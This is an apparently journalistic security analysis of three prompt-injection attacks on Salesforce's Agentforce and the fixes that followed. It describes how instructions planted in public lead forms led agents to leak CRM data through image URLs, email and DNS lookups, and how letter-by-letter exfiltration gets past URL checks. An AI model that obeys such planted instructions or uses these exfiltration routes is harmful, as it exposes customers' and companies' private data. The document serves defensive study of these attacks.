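Prompt defence, prompt injection detection and output cleaning are harder to excuse, because Salesforce's documents connect them with prompt injection. Either these controls were running and failed, or their coverage excluded agents or was limited to what the employee typed. In the second case, the mistake was applying controls for simple prompts to a system that reads strangers' messages. That explanation fits the documentation better, but only Salesforce can confirm it.

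Salesforce had also tested for such attacks. Its transparency report, published in April 2025, three months before Noma reported ForcedLeak to the company, describes penetration tests of Agentforce and attempts to make its models ignore their instructions. The report gives results for bias and unsafe language, including a 35% reduction in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs in a marketing feature, but none for attempts to extract customer data.

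After Noma's announcement, SecurityWeek reported that a Salesforce spokesperson said prompt injection remains a complex and evolving problem. According to The Hacker News, Salesforce called its new enforcement of Trusted URLs a "defense-in-depth" control, meaning one of several layers that can each stop an attack if the others fail. Layering makes sense for a company that had already admitted it couldn't reliably prevent injection, but it helps only if at least one layer checks for the attack in question. None of the Trust Layer controls in Salesforce's training units checks where an image in an agent's answer will be loaded from.

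## What Trusted URLs enforcement changed

Salesforce closed the one route Noma had used when it regained the expired domain. It addressed the more general problem on 8 September 2025, when it began enforcing Trusted URLs on the output of Agentforce and its Einstein AI products. From then on, an agent was supposed to include an external URL in an answer only if an administrator had approved it.

Salesforce announced Trusted URLs enforcement in an alert quoted by The Hacker News, calling it "a crucial defense-in-depth control against sensitive data escaping customer systems" after a prompt injection succeeds. Salesforce therefore expected some planted instructions to keep working and was trying to limit the damage.

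According to the alert, agents will neither generate malicious links nor call them. Blocking the calls would go beyond a browser's CSP, which has no effect on an address that an agent opens by itself. PromptArmor's description of the control, the most detailed from an outside source, covers only answers displayed in Agentforce's chat, so it doesn't confirm that calls are blocked.

It is unclear how much warning administrators got. The Hacker News dates the alert to earlier in September, at most a week before enforcement began. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, written after Noma's announcement, dates the alert to the previous week, when enforcement would already have started. TechNadu may have seen a later version of the notice, and Salesforce may also have written to customers directly.

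### Removing the address before display

Administrators already used the Trusted URLs feature to add outside domains to the CSP that Salesforce sends to browsers. Salesforce then gave the same list a second purpose.

The browser applies CSP once the agent's answer is on the page, while redaction happens earlier. According to PromptArmor, Salesforce's software replaces every untrusted address in the answer with `[URL_REDACTED]` before the page displays it, so the browser has no untrusted address to request.

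Redaction also protects against clickable links, which the image rule doesn't cover, by leaving the employee nothing to click. Without it, planted text could make an agent write "click here to sign in again" with a link that contains customer data in its address or leads to a fake login page. PromptArmor says the software also removes untrusted addresses from HTML and CSS, including those of background images and iframes, which display one web page inside another.

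PromptArmor's last example is a fake login screen drawn over the chat. Redaction should stop it from stealing passwords, because the screen has to send the password somewhere and redaction should remove that address. PromptArmor also says redaction stops this attack, but on the grounds that the screen must load content from the attacker's server. Plain HTML can draw a convincing password box without loading anything.

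CSP's advantage over redaction is that the browser applies it to an actual request, after working out the destination, so writing the address in an unusual way doesn't help the attacker. Redaction software has to recognise the address in the text first. Microsoft's link filter failed to do this in EchoLeak, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that researchers bypassed Salesforce's redaction in 2026. It makes sense to use both controls.

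### The ForcedLeak answer under the new control

If Noma had repeated its test after 8 September, with the domain still in its hands, the attack should have gone like this:

1. The agent reads the lead, follows the planted text and writes an answer that ends with the image tag, just as it did in July.
2. Salesforce's software finds the image's address and checks whether cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com is trusted.
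3. It isn't, so the software replaces the whole address, including the leads' email addresses at the end of it, with the placeholder.
4. The employee's browser displays the answer without contacting Noma's server.

The prompt injection still succeeds in this version. The agent still looks up other people's email addresses because a stranger told it to, and it may repeat them in its reply or in the draft email. Redaction would leave them there, because an email address isn't a web address.

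If an administrator had put *.my-salesforce-cms.com on the company's Trusted URLs list while Salesforce still held the domain, the software would find a match in step 3 and leave the address alone. Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs* says that a new entry permits images by default, so the browser's CSP would also allow the image, and Noma would receive the email addresses.

So the new control has the same weakness as the old one when a domain changes hands, because both identify the domain by name. The two controls also aren't fully independent, since one bad entry can open both. An administrator could have avoided that by turning off the entry's permission for images. The browser would then have refused the image, unless Salesforce's own part of the policy allowed it. But the address would still have appeared in the answer, and an attacker could have asked for a link instead and hoped that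 the employee clicked it.

### Salesforce's own entries

The expired domain in ForcedLeak was probably never on a customer's Trusted URLs list. Salesforce adds its own addresses to each part of the CSP so that its products work together, "even though those URLs aren't defined as trusted URLs", according to its documentation. Salesforce says it updates these addresses regularly, but ForcedLeak showed that it had missed at least one update.

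It isn't clear from the public documentation whether these built-in entries are also exempt from redaction. TechNadu reports that "standard Salesforce org URLs" are allowed by default, which could mean the whole built-in list or only the addresses of the customer's own Salesforce account (which Salesforce calls an "org").

The difference matters most for the possible route through Amazon's domain. If redaction ignores the built-in entries, the enforcement closed that route even if the browser's policy never changed, but if redaction accepts them and Amazon's domain is still on the list, the route may still be open. PromptArmor says the software removes any address that isn't marked as trusted, which suggests that it ignores the built-in entries, but PromptArmor doesn't report testing an Amazon address.

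### What an administrator has to decide

Salesforce enforced Trusted URLs itself, so customers had nothing to install, although Infosecurity Magazine advised companies to apply the patches immediately. Customers had to work out which outside addresses their agents needed and add them as Trusted URLs.

Only someone with permission both to customise the application and to modify all data can do this. A salesperson whose agent has stopped showing links will have to ask for help. For each entry, the administrator mainly decides four things:

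- **Address:** the entry needs a domain and can include a port.
- **Wildcard:** the entry can begin with an asterisk, like those on Salesforce's own list.
- **Type of content:** separate settings allow images, fonts, stylesheets, audio and video, iframes, and connections made by scripts.
- **Pages:** the entry can apply everywhere, which is the default, or only to Salesforce's main interface, to websites built with its Experience Cloud product, or to custom pages.

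The last two settings control the CSP. The documentation doesn't specify whether they also affect redaction. If they don't, an entry meant only to let a public website load a font would also let an agent write links to that domain.

TechNadu warns that an approved address is permitted throughout the org, not just for agents. The bigger problem is probably that an address approved for another purpose may now be permitted for agents too. Many companies will have had entries on the list from before September 2025, perhaps for a map on a web page or a supplier's logo. Whoever approved the logo was not considering whether an AI agent that reads strangers' messages should be able to send addresses to that domain.

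Customers also have to watch for expired domains in their own Trusted URLs lists. If a supplier goes out of business and its domain goes back on sale, the old entry creates the same weakness that Noma found in Salesforce's list. Salesforce can't easily prevent this, because it doesn't know which of its customers' suppliers still exist. Administrators can deactivate an entry without deleting it, which is a fairly safe way to find out whether anyone still needs it.

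Some entries on older lists don't work. Until February 2025, administrators could save incorrectly written addresses, which Salesforce leaves out of the CSP it sends to browsers. Salesforce recommends removing them so that the list shows what is actually approved.

### Wildcards and Google Docs

PromptArmor advises administrators to avoid wildcards that cover sites where outsiders can publish content, and to turn off images for any domain whose images they don't need to display. Both precautions are sensible, but administrators won't always take them, for practical reasons. Salesforce presents wildcards as a way to reduce repetition. For some Experience Cloud sites, it also recommends keeping the CSP header below 3 KB for each group of pages, and one wildcard takes up much less of that space than a dozen exact names.

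A trusted domain can be too broad even without a wildcard. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* covers a product that redacts URLs by default and can use a company's external files, such as those in Google Drive. To finish connecting these files, an administrator adds their source as a trusted URL, and Salesforce gives https://docs.google.com as an example.

PromptArmor extracted email from Superhuman through this domain, using a Google form. Salesforce's instructions tell the administrator to enter a name and the address and then click Save, but they don't mention turning off images. If images are on by default here as well, a company that follows the instructions exactly would approve the domain for both redaction and image loading. An attacker could then try the same method on the agent.

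Nobody has reported doing this to Coworker, and Salesforce may have another check that would stop it. But most companies could probably turn off images for docs.google.com without losing anything they need, since they want documents from that address, not pictures. An entry for documents alone would be even better, but Salesforce's documentation describes entries with a domain and an optional port, and no way to specify a folder.

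### Legitimate links that disappeared

Redaction removes unapproved addresses whether they are malicious or useful. According to TechNadu, this is likely to disrupt answers with images from outside domains, links to another company's documentation, and feedback forms. For example, if a support agent used to send customers to a supplier's manual, the link would disappear until an administrator approved the supplier's domain.

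Agentforce seems to redact some links even when their domains are in Trusted URLs. One user reported that the standard action for answering questions from a company's help articles replaced each article link with an address on the company's own Salesforce site ending in "URL_Redacted". The user had already added the relevant domains to Trusted URLs and couldn't change how the action displayed its output.

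The links went to the company's own articles, which one might expect the default entries to cover. The report came from a sandbox, a test copy of a Salesforce account, and a configuration mistake could have caused the problem. A single complaint also doesn't show how common the problem is. But an answer based on a help article is much less useful if the reader can't open the article to check it.

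Missing links can also weaken the control indirectly. An administrator who gets a complaint every day about a different missing link has a good reason to approve a broad wildcard.

### Trusting an exact address

Salesforce checks whether a domain is trusted. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company decided against relying on that check for ChatGPT. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a strict list of sites produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them without reading.

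OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public. Its crawler, a program that visits web pages and records the addresses it finds, has no access to users' conversations. An agent can load an address automatically only if the crawler has recorded that same address. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

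The reasoning is that an address that already existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. In ForcedLeak, the crawler could have recorded Noma's domain, or even the image's address without the added data, but not an address ending in the email addresses that the agent had just looked up. The check would have stopped the image from loading automatically, whoever owned the domain. It would do the same if the data were sent to an Amazon server or through a filled-in Google form.

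The check suits a CRM less well. Many links that a salesperson needs lead to private pages, such as a contract in a shared folder, which no public crawler will have seen. The salesperson would get a warning for nearly every one, and OpenAI itself points out that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. Most companies also couldn't run a crawler that covers much of the web, though Salesforce perhaps could.

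Some data can still leak. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023, describes how. An attacker sets up one public page for each letter and digit, 36 in all, and waits for the crawler to record them. Text planted by the attacker then tells the agent to spell out the data by opening these pages one after another, and the attacker reads the data from the order of the visits.

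This is slow, because a 24-character email address takes 24 requests, and the attacker needs extra pages for the @ sign and the dot. A single image in ForcedLeak might have carried about 300 email addresses, which would take around 7,200 requests to spell out. With a page for every pair of letters and digits (36 × 36 = 1,296 pages), the attacker could roughly halve that. Browsers also make the method harder to use, because they may deliver requests out of order or reuse a saved copy of a page they have already opened. The researcher suggests forbidding an agent to open the same URL twice in a session, which would make most words impossible to spell this way.

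*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how a researcher used this method to get past a similar exact-address rule at Anthropic, by making Claude follow links letter by letter. Anthropic has since closed the gap. The method suits short secrets, such as a name or a password, much better than a customer list.

The Embrace The Red post calls OpenAI's design a significant improvement but warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature, just as an earlier version was left out of the macOS and iOS apps. Salesforce faces the same risk. PromptArmor stresses that its findings apply to Agentforce's chat in the Salesforce web application and that Salesforce has many other AI features.

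### Glean's choice between the two

Glean, which sells an AI assistant for searching a company's documents, lets customers choose how strictly to match addresses. Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes a check that doesn't need a crawler. It tests whether an address in the answer came from a legitimate source, such as the user's message or a connected information source the company trusts, for example a CRM.

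With "match by full URL", the software trusts an address returned by a trusted tool only if the model repeats it exactly. Noma's image would fail this test because the lead contained an address with a placeholder, which the agent filled in.

With "match by domain", a URL passes if a trusted tool has returned another URL on the same domain. This would be a poor choice for a CRM that accepts web forms. An attacker can include his own domain in the form text, which the CRM returns when the agent opens the lead. On a plain reading of Glean's documentation, that domain then counts as trusted, so he wouldn't need an expired one. A company can avoid this by excluding the CRM from its trusted tools, but the check may then treat useful links in CRM records as untrusted.

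Full matching still allows the letter-by-letter method, since an attacker could put 36 complete addresses in the lead and let the agent choose among them. The Description field holds 42,000 characters, enough for about 1,000 addresses of 40 characters each.

Glean's customers can also approve whole domains, as with Trusted URLs, and any URL on an approved domain passes even if the model has changed it. The comparison below assumes that the company hasn't approved the domains in question.

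| Rule | Noma's image address, filled in by the agent | A link to a private contract in a shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, domain not on the list | Removed | Removed |
| Salesforce, domain on the list | Kept | Kept |
| OpenAI, exact public address | Not loaded automatically | Warning |
| Glean, full URL | Removed | Kept if a trusted tool returned it unchanged |
| Glean, domain | Kept if the CRM is a trusted tool | Kept if a trusted tool returned it |

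Glean's full matching does best on these two examples because its result depends on whether the model changed the address. But it also means an agent can't usefully build a link, for example by adding a customer's number to the address of an order page.

"Removed" in the table also depends on whether the company has set Glean to redact untrusted addresses or flag them for review. With flagging, the answer reaches the employee unchanged, the image loads, and the company learns about the leak from a log. Even with redaction on, Glean removes only addresses it rates as medium severity or higher.

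### Confirmation before an agent acts

Checking the URLs in an agent's answer does not stop the agent from cancelling an order or changing a customer's phone number. PromptArmor says these actions need other defences, such as a person's approval. Salesforce had already extended its use of approval in August 2025, after Noma's report and before it began enforcing Trusted URLs.

On 14 August, Salesforce announced that two standard actions for updating a customer's contact details would require confirmation. On 25 August it added eight more actions, which create support cases or add comments to them, cancel orders, finalise deliveries and reservations, and reset passwords. The notices don't mention Noma, and their timing is equally consistent with a response to Noma's report and a review that Salesforce had already begun.

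The August changes would not have stopped ForcedLeak. The ten actions they cover all change something, but the attack only needed the agent to look up leads and write an answer. Query Records, the general lookup action, isn't among the ten. Even if the agent had asked for confirmation before searching the leads, the employee would probably have agreed, because they had just requested help with a lead. The data was stolen when the browser loaded an image, which isn't an agent action and so wouldn't have triggered a confirmation.

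Confirmation is more useful against the larger harms that Noma described, such as altered records. If an employee asks for a summary of a lead and the agent asks for permission to cancel an order, the request should look odd. Confirmation helps less when the attacker is the user, because a customer who tricks a public-facing service agent into resetting someone else's password will also confirm the reset.

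Salesforce warned that service agents would ask for confirmation more often. This has the same drawback as OpenAI's link warnings, because people who see many harmless requests stop reading them. The change also applies only to standard actions. Salesforce recommends requiring confirmation for sensitive actions that customers build themselves, but customers have to turn it on.

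## How later attacks tested the fix

In April 2026, seven months after Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs, the start-up Capsule Security published another attack on Agentforce, called PipeLeak. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security firm Zenity, published a third, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. Like ForcedLeak, both attacks began with instructions typed into a public lead form, and both extracted customer data. PipeLeak sent the data by email, which URL redaction doesn't check. SalesBleed got an unapproved web address past the redaction.

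### PipeLeak sent the data by email

Capsule's demonstration, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), went roughly like this:

1. The attacker submits a lead form that contains instructions for the agent.
2. An employee asks the agent to review or process that lead.
3. The agent runs an action called GetLeadsInformation, which retrieves lead records from the CRM.
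4. The agent emails the records out of the company.

The agent sent many other leads' records along with the attacker's own. VentureBeat reported in *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) that the employee got no sign that data had left. In ForcedLeak, an observant employee might at least have noticed a strange image at the end of the answer.

Email works better than an image address for stealing data. A message can hold far more text than a web address, and the attacker needs only a free mailbox instead of a domain and a server. The browser's CSP can't block the email because the agent sends it, not the browser. Redacting web addresses doesn't help either, since an emailed customer list needn't contain any.

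Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the testers "did not get to any limitation" and that the agent would leak "all the CRM". The first claim describes the test, but without a record count it's hard to know how far the testers went. The second goes beyond the published demonstration, which retrieved leads. To leak accounts, support cases and contracts as well, the agent would need actions that can read them.

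PipeLeak probably didn't depend on anything that changed after ForcedLeak. An agent that could read leads and send email without asking permission would also have been vulnerable in July 2025. The attack therefore shows a gap in what Trusted URLs covers, which PromptArmor also pointed out, rather than a malfunction in the control.

Capsule found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and Microsoft scored it at 7.5. The attacker typed a fake system message into a comment field on a SharePoint form. Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still emailed the customer data. Microsoft's data loss prevention software, which is meant to stop confidential information from leaving, did not trigger because the agent had used an ordinary, authorised Outlook action.

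### Salesforce's reply about configuration

According to CSO Online, Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection worked but called the method of extracting data "configuration-specific" because customers could set the agent to ask a person before sending. Capsule objected that the default setting was insecure.

Salesforce was right that the configuration mattered. The attack needed one action that could return leads other than the one under review, and another that could send email without confirmation. The name GetLeadsInformation also differs from that of the ready-made lookup action, Query Records, so Capsule may have tested an agent with custom actions. Salesforce already recommended confirmation for custom actions.

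Salesforce's August 2025 notices don't make clear what it had done about its own email actions. Salesforce wrote that it was applying the measure to "all Agentforce Standard actions", but none of the ten actions it named sends email. A customer could have assumed from the general statement that email was covered.

After VentureBeat's article appeared, a Salesforce spokesperson said that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that confirmation was now on by default for email actions, according to Claw Times. TechTarget, summarising a Dark Reading article, also reports that Salesforce addressed the issue. Salesforce had begun requiring confirmation for cancelling orders and resetting passwords almost eight months earlier. By changing the default for email, it largely conceded Capsule's objection, since an optional safeguard protects few customers if most never turn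 it on.

Salesforce had published no advisory about PipeLeak when Capsule disclosed it, so an administrator who didn't read security news might not have known to check older agents. It's unclear whether the new default also changed existing agents.

### What confirmation can do about email

User confirmation is a better defense against PipeLeak than against ForcedLeak, because PipeLeak sends data out through an action, and the software can ask the user to approve that action before any data leaves. A request to send an email should look strange to an employee who asked only for a summary.

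A prompt to confirm an email would look much less strange in Noma's test, because the employee's request included an email to the lead. He would notice the theft only if the confirmation screen showed the whole body of the email and he saw other customers' details in it. Some agents process new leads automatically, with no employee present to confirm anything. In those cases, Salesforce would have to hold the email until someone looked at it, or the customer would have to turn confirmation off.

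Paz dismissed the approach, telling VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." This exaggerates Salesforce's fix, which required approval for email, not for every operation. A salesperson who approves five outgoing emails a day still saves the time of looking up records and writing drafts.

Capsule also sells software that automatically checks each action before an agent runs it, so the company benefits if human approval seems impractical. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) covers its launch, on the same day it published PipeLeak. Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's technology chief, told VentureBeat that software that judges an agent's intent "cannot always work". CrowdStrike sells a different approach, which tracks what agents did.

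Another possible defence is a list of approved email recipients, like the Trusted URLs list for web addresses. VentureBeat suggests a similar control for Copilot Studio, restricting agents to internal recipients. But a sales agent has to write to strangers. Limiting it to addresses already in the CRM wouldn't stop the attacker, because he added his own address by submitting the form. The rule would have to allow mail to a lead but block other people's data in it, so the software would have to judge the message's content.

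### SalesBleed got an address past redaction

Zenity attacked the control that Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak. As in ForcedLeak, the instructions arrived through Web-to-Lead and took effect when an agent processed the record. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent then looked up account data, including company names and deal sizes, and sent it out in a way that avoided redaction.

Zenity reported the redaction bypass to Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August. The fix took seven to eleven weeks, depending on the day in June, compared with six weeks for ForcedLeak. Zenity waited another five weeks before publishing. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no customer who lost data through the attack.

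Zenity used its payload to request only company names and deal sizes, but the researchers said they could have requested anything the agent's Query Records action could access. In a typical setup, that includes accounts and contacts. Query Records comes with the product, so Salesforce would have had more trouble attributing this attack to an unusual configuration.

The bypass was possible because two pieces of software process the agent's answer, each with its own rules for recognising a web address. The redactor first removes any address that isn't approved, and other software then turns the remaining text into a formatted page. People write addresses in many ways, and display software tends to accept loosely written ones. If it accepts a form that the redactor doesn't recognise, the redactor leaves the address in the text, and the employee's browser receives a working address.

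EchoLeak had exploited a similar mismatch in Microsoft's products a year earlier. Salesforce can correct the redactor each time someone finds an address format it misses, but a sturdier design would check the finished page, after the display software has identified the addresses, so that the two programs couldn't interpret the text differently. Salesforce hasn't said which kind of repair it made.

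### How looking up a domain name can carry data

SalesBleed sent the data out through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the numerical address of a website from its name. The lookup comes before any contact with the website, and it can leak data even if that contact never happens. In general it works like this:

1. The agent writes a web address with stolen data at the front of the name. An invented example is `acme-50000.example.com`, for a $50,000 deal with a company called Acme.
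2. The employee's computer asks a resolver, a server that the company or its internet provider usually runs, where to find that name.
3. The resolver has never seen the name before, so it passes the question to the name server responsible for example.com.
4. The attacker runs that name server and records the question. He now knows about the deal with Acme, whatever answer his server gives.

ForcedLeak put the data after the question mark in an image address, which only the web server receives. This attack puts the data in the domain name, so it reaches the attacker before any page or image loads.

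The domain lookup was probably useful to Zenity because Salesforce had two controls. Even if an image address had slipped past the redactor, the browser's CSP should have blocked the image. But browsers can look up a domain name without loading anything from it, for example to save time if the user later clicks a link. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't explain what triggered the lookup in Zenity's test.

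Lookups carry less than image addresses do. A full domain name can have at most 253 characters, divided by dots into parts of no more than 63. If the attacker's own domain and the dots take up about 23 characters, and each company name and deal size takes 25, then:

(253 − 23) ÷ 25 ≈ 9 deals per lookup

One ForcedLeak image address might have held about 300 email addresses. Sending that many would take around 33 DNS lookups, and somewhat more after the attacker had rewritten the @ signs, which domain names don't allow. That is inconvenient, but even nine deals could be valuable to a competitor.

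A company can record its employees' lookups, and anyone who examined them would notice long names full of customer data. Redaction is still the better place to stop the leak, because the browser has no name to look up if the redactor recognises and removes the address.

### Phishing through Slack

三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that Zenity's attack could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or other secrets, usually with a link to a fake page.

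A phishing message posted in Slack by the company's own agent could be more dangerous than the same message in an email. Spam filters can examine email from outside the company, and employees have learned to be suspicious of it. The agent's post appears among colleagues' messages under a familiar name. The attacker still needs somebody to believe the message and click, but employees may be more likely to do so because they trust the company.

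The Slack version can also harm people without access to the CRM, who can lose a password because a salesperson asked about a lead. Limiting the agent to a single lead record wouldn't prevent this, since the attacker's own record contains everything needed for the message.

### The three attacks compared

| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Description field of a Web-to-Lead form | Public lead form | Web-to-Lead form |
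| Employee action | Ask the agent to check the lead and answer its questions | Ask the agent to review or process the lead | Have the agent process the lead |
| Data reached in the demonstration | Leads' email addresses | Many lead records | Company names, deal sizes and other account data |
| Way out | Image request to a lapsed domain | Email sent by the agent | Domain name lookup |
| Control defeated or avoided | CSP, which still approved the domain | URL redaction, which doesn't cover email | URL redaction, which missed the address |
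| Repair | Domain recovered; Trusted URLs enforced from 8 September 2025 | Scenario "remediated"; confirmation on by default for email actions | Redaction bypass fixed by 18 August 2026 |

All three teams got in through a form that accepted arbitrary text from people who hadn't logged in. Noma found this entry point in 2025, and Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) still describes it. Salesforce can hardly change this, because a contact form has to accept text from strangers.

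### Whether the attacks were "zero-click"

Infosecurity Magazine calls SalesBleed a set of "zero-click" vulnerabilities that needed no interaction from the victim. Antipov (2026) also writes, in the headline of *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, that Agentforce leaked data without a click. He adds in the summary that the planted instruction stayed inactive until an employee asked the AI to process the record.

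In older usage, a zero-click attack needs nothing from the victim. For example, a malicious message might take over a phone that nobody is using. By this standard, SalesBleed isn't zero-click if an employee has to ask the agent something. Zenity uses the term more loosely. Describing work that its technology chief, Michael Bargury, presented in 2024, Zenity wrote that "everyday interactions" with Microsoft 365 Copilot could turn routine use into a "0click compromise". Under that definition, the victim can do something, as long as it's part of their normal work and they don't click on anything the attacker sent. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* uses the phrase "little or no user interaction", which allows for both meanings.

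Other reporters apply the stricter test for zero-click attacks. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) covers an attack by the researcher Håkon Måløy, in which hidden text in a document makes Copilot falsify the figures in a report. The article says the attack is not zero-click because a user has to ask Copilot to draft or edit something. ForcedLeak depends on a similar request, since an employee has to ask Agentforce to process a lead.

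"No suspicious click" would describe all three Agentforce attacks more accurately. The phrase still conveys that training employees to avoid strange links wouldn't have protected them, without implying that a company is exposed as soon as a form arrives. The instructions do nothing unless someone asks the agent about the lead or an automatic process passes the lead to it.

The strict meaning would apply to an agent that handles every new lead automatically. The attacker could then submit a form at night and have the data before anyone arrived at work. Planted instructions are probably a bigger concern for companies that want this automation than for companies whose employees start each request.

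### Whether closing the exits is enough

The case for Salesforce's approach is that each repair closed a route that worked. Noma's method cost very little. After Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs, an attacker sending data through the agent's answer had to find an address that the redactor would miss, and Zenity also used a slower channel. That is harder, and it probably rules out many casual attackers.

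Stealing data by email didn't become harder in the same way. PipeLeak may have been easier than ForcedLeak against a company whose agent could send mail freely, because the attacker didn't need to find a lapsed domain. Salesforce made that route harder only when it changed the default confirmation setting in 2026.

Published attacks also give a biased picture of how well a repair works, because any team that tried to get past redaction and gave up would have had little reason to announce it. So two successes in a year don't mean the control usually fails. But an attacker needs only one way to get data out, and researchers had demonstrated three in the eleven months between Noma's report and Zenity's.

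The opposing argument, which Zenity's researchers roughly share, is that Salesforce keeps blocking ways for data to leave while the agent still obeys text in records. They said that any agent that reads outsiders' records, displays links or images and can reach sensitive data "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place". This is the lethal trifecta again, and none of Salesforce's known repairs stopped the agent from reading outsiders' records or treating text in them as instructions.

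That argument against Salesforce would be stronger if anyone knew how to make a model reliably ignore such text. Microsoft's response to Måløy suggests how difficult this is. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft first blocked the wording of his original prompt and then moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy said the full attack worked with modified instructions on GPT-5.6 the next day, and that the same kind of attack still worked when he published in July 2026. Microsoft's attempt to stop the agent from following such instructions held up less well than Salesforce's recovery of the expired domain.

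It is therefore reasonable for Salesforce to block the routes by which data can leave, but customers shouldn't treat this as a complete fix. Agents also keep gaining new routes, because each new action that writes to Slack, sends a file or opens a web page adds one that someone has to check. Salesforce's customers can add such actions themselves.

A customer can also reduce the data an attacker can steal by giving the agent that reads web forms access only to the lead it is processing. This would have greatly reduced the data lost in all three demonstrations, including the two published after Salesforce designed its first fix. It would also have protected customers during the weeks between each report and its fix, when they didn't yet know how data could get out.
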